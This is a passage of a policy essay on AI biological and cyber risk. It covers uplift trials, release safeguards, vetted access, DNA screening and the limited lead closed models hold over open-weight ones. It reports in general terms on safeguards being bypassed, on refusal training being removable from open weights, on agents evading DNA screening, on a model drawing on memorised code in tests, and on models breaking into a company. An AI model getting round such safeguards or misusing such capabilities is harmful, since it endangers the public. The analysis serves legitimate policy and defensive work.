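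Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents plan experiments and operate equipment in response to ordinary written requests. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some breakdowns. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not cells or animals. The study doesn't show that a novice could do dangerous work there, but laboratories like this could eventually make the manual skills in Hong and colleagues' trial less important.

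It is also unclear how far uplift would raise the overall danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The smaller increase makes sense if novices are only one possible source of such outbreaks. Forecasts about such a rare event are much weaker evidence than the trial itself.

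### Release decisions from 2025 to 2026

AI companies began restricting models because of biological risks before this evidence was available. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards in its policy. It hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but could no longer rule that out. According to Zhang, Knight and colleagues, Anthropic's own trials contributed to the decision by finding notable uplift for novices on an exercise about acquiring biological weapons. The researchers note that earlier trials of this kind sometimes had only eight to ten participants.

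OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological or chemical harm, but it treated the agent as having "High" capability in those areas under its safety policy and added safeguards. Both companies accepted some loss of usefulness to guard against an unproven risk.

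Anthropic was more certain by 2026, when *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reported that its tests showed Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious person significant uplift, including abilities they could not find elsewhere. Anthropic therefore blocked almost all biology questions when it released the model in June. Requests that a classifier flags go to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic said it would otherwise have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards.

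This amounted to releasing the model in every subject except one. It was a sensible compromise for most users, but people who asked about their symptoms or a blood test were also switched to a weaker model. On 7 August Anthropic introduced a more precise classifier, which it said reduced these switches by about 85%. If people were still asking the same kinds of questions, most of those Anthropic diverted at launch were harmless by its own later judgement.

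The 85% figure measures convenience rather than safety. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and ambiguous research questions, but didn't say in its announcement how many the classifier misses. Fable 5 continued to block professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

Anthropic later released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, to vetted users. It tested Mythos 5.1 with automated questions, expert red-teamers and a tabletop exercise that paired PhD-level biologists with AI experts. Anthropic concluded that the model was more capable than Mythos 5 but did not reach the next risk tier in its policy, so it kept the same biological safeguards.

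| Model | Developer's judgement about biology | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out that it needed stricter safeguards | Public release with stricter safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | "High" capability, as a precaution | Public release with added safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Could not confidently rule out help to moderately resourced states | Public release |
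| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Could give significant uplift | Public release with almost all biology blocked |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | More capable, but below the next tier | Access for vetted US organisations |

Much less is public about what governments tested. American and British testers examined Opus 4 before its release, including for chemical and biological risks, and AISI tested ChatGPT agent's safeguards against biological misuse. Neither government published detailed findings. What Anthropic has published about CAISI's work on Fable 5 concerns the cyber safeguards. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5.1 doesn't attribute any of the biological tests to a government. The American early-access scheme wouldn't have required government biological tests, since its threshold covers only hacking ability.

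### Vetted access for life scientists

Blocking requests about biology also blocks people who develop medicines. The same request can be innocent or dangerous, because scientists often have to grow a disease-causing organism to make a vaccine against it. A classifier evaluates only the request, so companies have started to check who is asking.

OpenAI offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have a contract with it. In choosing them, OpenAI looks at signs of good governance and safety, including biosafety and security controls, according to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to models with safeguards designed for research and development. Anthropic developed the programme's access to Mythos-class models with the US government and announced on 27 August that it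 had enrolled the first participants. Biology researchers have to use Anthropic's Opus models until they can join.

Like Project Glasswing, such programmes choose who gets a powerful model, but vetted biologists mostly use it for research that would be valuable even if no attacker existed.

Vetting also excludes some attackers better than others. An amateur with no institution would probably fail the checks, but Zhang's radicalised microbiologist might work at an institution that passes. Companies therefore still need to monitor approved users, and the institutions need to supervise their staff.

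Mythos 5.1 was initially available only to a set of American organisations, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to include others. Restricting access this way may make supervision easier, but an outbreak could start anywhere, and foreign vaccine researchers could help protect Americans too.

AI may also help people rebuild what a developer has withheld. Some developers of specialised biological tools publish only part of how the tools work, partly to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. If agents become good at this, vetting people before they can use the original tool will do much less to prevent misuse.

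Competing models can weaken restrictions in the same way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared several models on a test of knowledge about human pathogens, and all beat the human experts' score. The five best, from different developers, scored within one percentage point of each other. The report cautions that a related virology test doesn't measure whether someone could carry out an attack from start to finish. Still, if the other models give similar help, one company's vetting programme does little to stop a determined user.

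### Screening orders for DNA

DNA screening works regardless of which AI model an attacker uses. Many biologists order synthetic DNA from companies instead of making it themselves. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with known dangerous ones and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. If something looks wrong, the company can ask questions or refuse the order.

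Sentinel Bio, an organisation that funds biosecurity work, considers synthetic DNA an outstanding point at which to control biotechnology. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set four goals for 2030:

- More than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, screen both orders and customers.
- A bad actor can't easily tell which companies might let a dangerous order through.
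- Legitimate customers can still get DNA cheaply and easily.
- In realistic tests, 90% of companies recognise dangerous sequences.

The second goal matters because incomplete screening is easy to avoid if buyers know where the gaps are. If four out of five companies screen, a buyer who chooses one at random faces a check 80% of the time, but a buyer who knows which company doesn't screen can always avoid the check.

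The US government's new DNA screening system applies only to federally funded science, so it does not cover privately funded laboratories or individuals. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the system is workable and that Congress could close this gap with legislative text that already exists.

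A law requiring nucleic acid synthesis screening has better prospects than many AI proposals. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) finds that screening has support from both parties and from companies in the industry, which want clear requirements. Hopkins also warns of deadlock in Congress, rules that companies shape to suit themselves, and technology that changes faster than the law. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes a government programme on these risks, and Hopkins wants requirements to build on the benchmarks NIST is developing.

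Britain published voluntary screening guidance for companies and their customers in October 2024. Hopkins also describes parallel efforts in the EU and New Zealand. She thinks American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies that wanted to sell in the United States would have to meet them.

Screening can fail as well. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents outperformed the median expert on tasks that included evading screening. Screening companies therefore have to keep testing and updating their systems, although the result doesn't mean an agent could carry out an attack. These companies may be among the best candidates for early access to a new biological model, since they could use it to find weaknesses in their checks. Unlike a vaccine, an improvement to screening software might be ready within weeks.

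Governments can also prepare for accidental harm. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI will lead more people to attempt ambitious experiments, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories without proper safety procedures. Laboratory accidents are more frequent than attacks, though usually less serious. A classifier that detects malicious requests may do little to prevent accidents, but better training and inspections would reduce them and make dangerous material harder to steal.

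### When tests cannot rule out a threshold

Zhang reports that when Anthropic made its February 2026 admission about Claude Opus 4.6, it also warned that ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime".

The trials help explain why. AI models already beat experts on several knowledge tests, so a high score no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from a merely knowledgeable one. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in 2025, yet a model of that generation made little difference to novices in the laboratory. Laboratory trials are more informative but slow. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it six months later, the same month that Anthropic made its admission about a newer model.

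Anthropic nevertheless concluded later in 2026 that the more capable Mythos 5.1 fell below its next tier. Its tests may have improved, or the warning may have been premature. The announcement omits how close the model came to that tier, so readers can't tell from it how much confidence to place in the conclusion.

Governments could pay for better evidence. In Hong and colleagues' trial, about 6.6% of novices finished the tasks without AI. If that rate held, a new trial would need at least 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as in the earlier trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate. A series of such trials could track new models and include trained scientists, but the results would always arrive after some release decisions.

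Officials therefore also need a way to decide under uncertainty. Let *p* be the chance that a model gives real help to attackers, *h* the expected harm if it does, and *r* the share of that harm that safeguards would prevent. The safeguards are worth having if *p* × *r* × *h* outweighs their drawbacks. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of giving real help, the expected harm if it does is 10,000 deaths, and safeguards would prevent half of them. The safeguards would save 100 lives on average. If they also blocked research and delayed medicines that would have saved 150 lives, they would do more harm than good.

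If more precise safeguards cut the harm to research by 85%, to about 23 lives, the same precaution would become well worth taking. Anthropic's new classifier probably reduces the harm by less than that, because it mostly unblocked everyday questions and still blocks the professional research that leads to new medicines.

In this calculation, a large enough guess for *h* can justify almost any restriction. Governments can limit this problem by publishing their assumptions and setting a date on which a restriction ends unless new evidence supports it. They can also concentrate on testing the safeguards, because a skilled team can measure how long it takes to get past a classifier even if nobody knows exactly how dangerous the model behind it is.

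Who bears the legal burden of proof also matters. Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill, the government would have to show evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk to keep a model restricted, which is hard to do with an inconclusive test. The EU's Code instead requires the developer to justify its judgement that the risk is acceptable and to leave a safety margin for weak testing. This suits biology better because the developer can't use uncertainty as a reason for release, but it could also delay a harmless model whose developer can't show that the risk is acceptable.

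Some decisions don't require knowing how much an AI model helps a novice. Congress could extend DNA screening to private buyers, for example, since a dangerous order is worth stopping whether the buyer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook.

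## Open-weight models, which cannot be recalled

Anthropic could refine Claude Fable 5's biology filter two months after release because every question to the model passes through a service that Anthropic or its hosting partners control. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up that control. Several of the strongest models of 2026, most of them Chinese, were released this way, which limits how long defenders can keep a head start.

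### What the developer loses

Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using and sharing them, even if the developer later withdraws them. Attackers don't need an account that the developer could close, and the developer can't see what people ask the model, so it learns about misuse only if somebody reports it. As AISI points out, monitoring, classifiers and bans all depend on controlling access. The main remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily.

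A faulty safeguard is a bigger problem in an open-weight model. After Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier, and every user got it at once. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, Anthropic could have published a corrected version, but an attacker would have kept the old one. The maker of the software under attack can still patch it, whichever model the attacker uses.

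The gang of five from the earlier example could afford AISI's testing budget, but couldn't switch off a closed model's classifiers. With an open model, it wouldn't have to, and it would also pay less. AISI estimates that a long attempt at its simulated network attack cost $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The cheaper models didn't get as far, but the gang could make more than seventy attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's.

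### From the NTIA report to tests of Chinese models

President Biden's 2023 executive order asked the Commerce Department to study open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported in July 2024 that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out later. It advised the government to gather evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew.

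That was a reasonable position at the time, but it did not specify what evidence would be enough. Zhang notes that government bodies, including NTIA, recognise restrictions on open release as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear mechanism for deciding when to use them.

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has since gathered some of the evidence, though for a different reason. America's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models, and NIST presented the centre's first DeepSeek evaluation, in 2025, as a response to the plan. That evaluation found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the best American ones. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

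CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known browser flaws, while Claude Mythos Preview earned 57.2%.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused during ten tasks that involved building a working attack, probably because those tasks, like a careful attacker's requests, didn't state a malicious purpose. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, although less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored how fully the model answered, not whether its answers were correct, so this result measures willingness to help rather than uplift.

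A larger limitation of the safeguard tests is that CAISI tried to get past the safeguards only by changing the prompts, and didn't test a copy of the model with its trained refusals removed. CAISI says its results are therefore a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. For an open model, that bound may be far below what a skilled attacker could do.

In July, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3, which scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's own report had put GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same test, so small differences between these reports mean little. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the testers could run only some of their tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone.

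These tests come too late to affect most releases. The centre published its Kimi K3 results unusually early, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. It reported on GLM-5.2 a month after that model's weights came out, and on GLM-5.3 about three weeks after. The reports can still warn defenders, and they give American companies an independent measure of their Chinese competitors.

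The White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly excludes open models, both Chinese and American. Stan reports that officials also left most open-source developers out of the August previews of the framework. The exclusion covers models that, unlike closed ones, nobody can correct or withdraw after release.

### Testing a model as an attacker might alter it

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025, its researchers trained copies to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as a well-funded attacker might, and tested those copies. Testing only the models as shipped would have missed what attackers could turn them into. The altered copies did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" threshold in both fields.

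According to Zhang, the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on questions about practical biological know-how and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same, which suggests that the marginal risk was small. OpenAI's researchers still concluded that the release could add some biological capability beyond what was already available.

This approach suits an irreversible release much better than testing only the official version. Its main weakness is that the researchers used 2025 methods, while an attacker can alter the same weights years later with better ones. A developer of open models therefore needs a larger safety margin than one that can add safeguards later.

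### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The head start it gave defenders would end, at the latest, when anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability.

The first serious candidate for an open-weight model with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. The weights came out less than five months after Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), says that models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but it also had a reason to play down GLM-5.3, because that would make its own head start look longer.

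Other evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview without clearly matching it. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes Anthropic's own results that way. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, and the model completed three at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for any open model. In a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 drew on code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so its score on that test may overstate how well it would find flaws in unfamiliar software.

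*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), from the research group Epoch AI, also compares GLM-5.3 with closed models. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) counts the 6-7 months back from late October, which would make GLM-5.3 about equal to the best closed models of late March or April, when Mythos Preview appeared. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release instead would put it level with those of January or February, before Mythos Preview. The Epoch figure therefore doesn't settle whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview.

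The evidence is clearer for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, and was the first open model to reach that level. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Unless Mythos 5 is worse at hacking than its predecessor, an open model has now matched Mythos Preview on this kind of test.

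The head start from Mythos Preview therefore lasted five to seven months, depending on whether GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro ended it. In June, Anthropic had expected many companies to have such models in another 6 to 12 months. At least one open model reached that level five months after that forecast.

Measurements of general ability often give shorter gaps. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a closed model's public release and the release of the first open-weight model with the same score.

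| Measured by | Ability | Open model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
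| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

Raschka's method leaves out models that companies keep private or restrict, so it understates how long a programme like Project Glasswing can stay ahead of open-weight models. For hacking ability, a lead of four to seven months is a fair planning figure. AISI measured six to ten months through most of 2025, but a developer planning a defender-first release shouldn't count on the longer end.

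### What defenders can finish in that time

Suppose repairs take 63 days on average and vary as Commey's model assumes. A flaw that defenders found on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview would have had about a 90% chance of being repaired before GLM-5.3's weights came out. A flaw they found a month before the weights came out would have had a 38% chance. Even a flaw found on the first day of Z.ai's two-week stage would have had about a 20% chance of being repaired during that stage. Open-source maintainers have been slower than this. Two days before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them still had no known patch.

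A fix protects nobody until users receive it. Mozilla publishes some fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them in an update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. But $1,000 is well within the gang's budget, so software makers now have a strong reason to shorten the time between writing a fix and delivering it.

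### The case for openness and the case for restriction

Open models give defenders help that closed ones sometimes refuse. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to investigate, but the safeguards on leading American models blocked the work. It used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen report that when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. An organisation can also run an open model on its own computers, so a hospital, for example, needn't send details of its security weaknesses to an AI company.

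Open weights also make independent scrutiny easier. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without asking Z.ai, and anyone with enough computing power could repeat the tests. Outsiders can't run Mythos Preview on their own servers. Open weights also limit the power of whoever controls access. If the White House or Anthropic leaves a company off its list of partners, the company can still download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

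One argument for restriction is that attackers get all these benefits too. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Z.ai had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but anyone who runs the weights privately can leave those out. Zhang adds that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to guard against every attack. He also cites early polling in which experts leaned towards the view that AI would favour attackers in the short term.

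It is still uncertain whether this has caused much harm. In October Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, because little seemed to have changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. After the "Black October" disclosures, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but admitted to being nervous and thought "fine" may understate the expense and disruption to come.

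A quiet month is weak evidence that open models are safe, partly because nobody can watch what people do with them. Black October is also weak evidence that open models cause severe harm, since defenders found the PHP flaws using closed models. Lambert is right that people who predicted such harm made a testable claim. If the next year passes without unusually damaging attacks, they should lower their estimates.

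Restriction also works only if other developers hold back. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and American security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable models with open weights. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the leading American open model, on 1 December, four weeks after the more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. If Kimi is also better at hacking, blocking Ergo would have denied attackers very little, and it would have left American defenders who want an open model more dependent on Chinese ones. The first open model to reach a new level of capability would add much more risk, so its release is the one most worth delaying.

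### How biology changes the argument

An open model's hacking ability becomes less dangerous as people repair the flaws it can find. By 2030, GLM-5.3 may be a threat mainly to old routers and neglected servers. Open release also speeds up some repairs, because maintainers can use the same model to find flaws. Delaying open release by several months is therefore a reasonable compromise for most hacking abilities, provided defenders use the delay well.

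Help with growing a dangerous virus doesn't become obsolete in this way, because nobody can patch the human body as they would software. Having many more defenders also helps less, because most of them can't develop or test a vaccine. Delaying the model's release by a few months would leave it nearly as dangerous. The case for withholding weights is therefore much stronger for a model that gives novices or lone scientists real help with biological weapons.

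Open weights still have some value in biology. Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations, so an open model may be the only good one available to a vaccine researcher in Kenya. Outside scientists also need access to weights for some kinds of safety research. But a developer could serve many of these people by checking who they are and giving them supervised access, which is harder to arrange for the millions of people who maintain software.

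Anthropic released Fable 5 with a filter that blocks biology. A developer of open models can't rely on this approach because users can remove the filter. The nearest equivalent is to leave dangerous biological material out of the model's training, but AISI found with protein models that further training can undo this.
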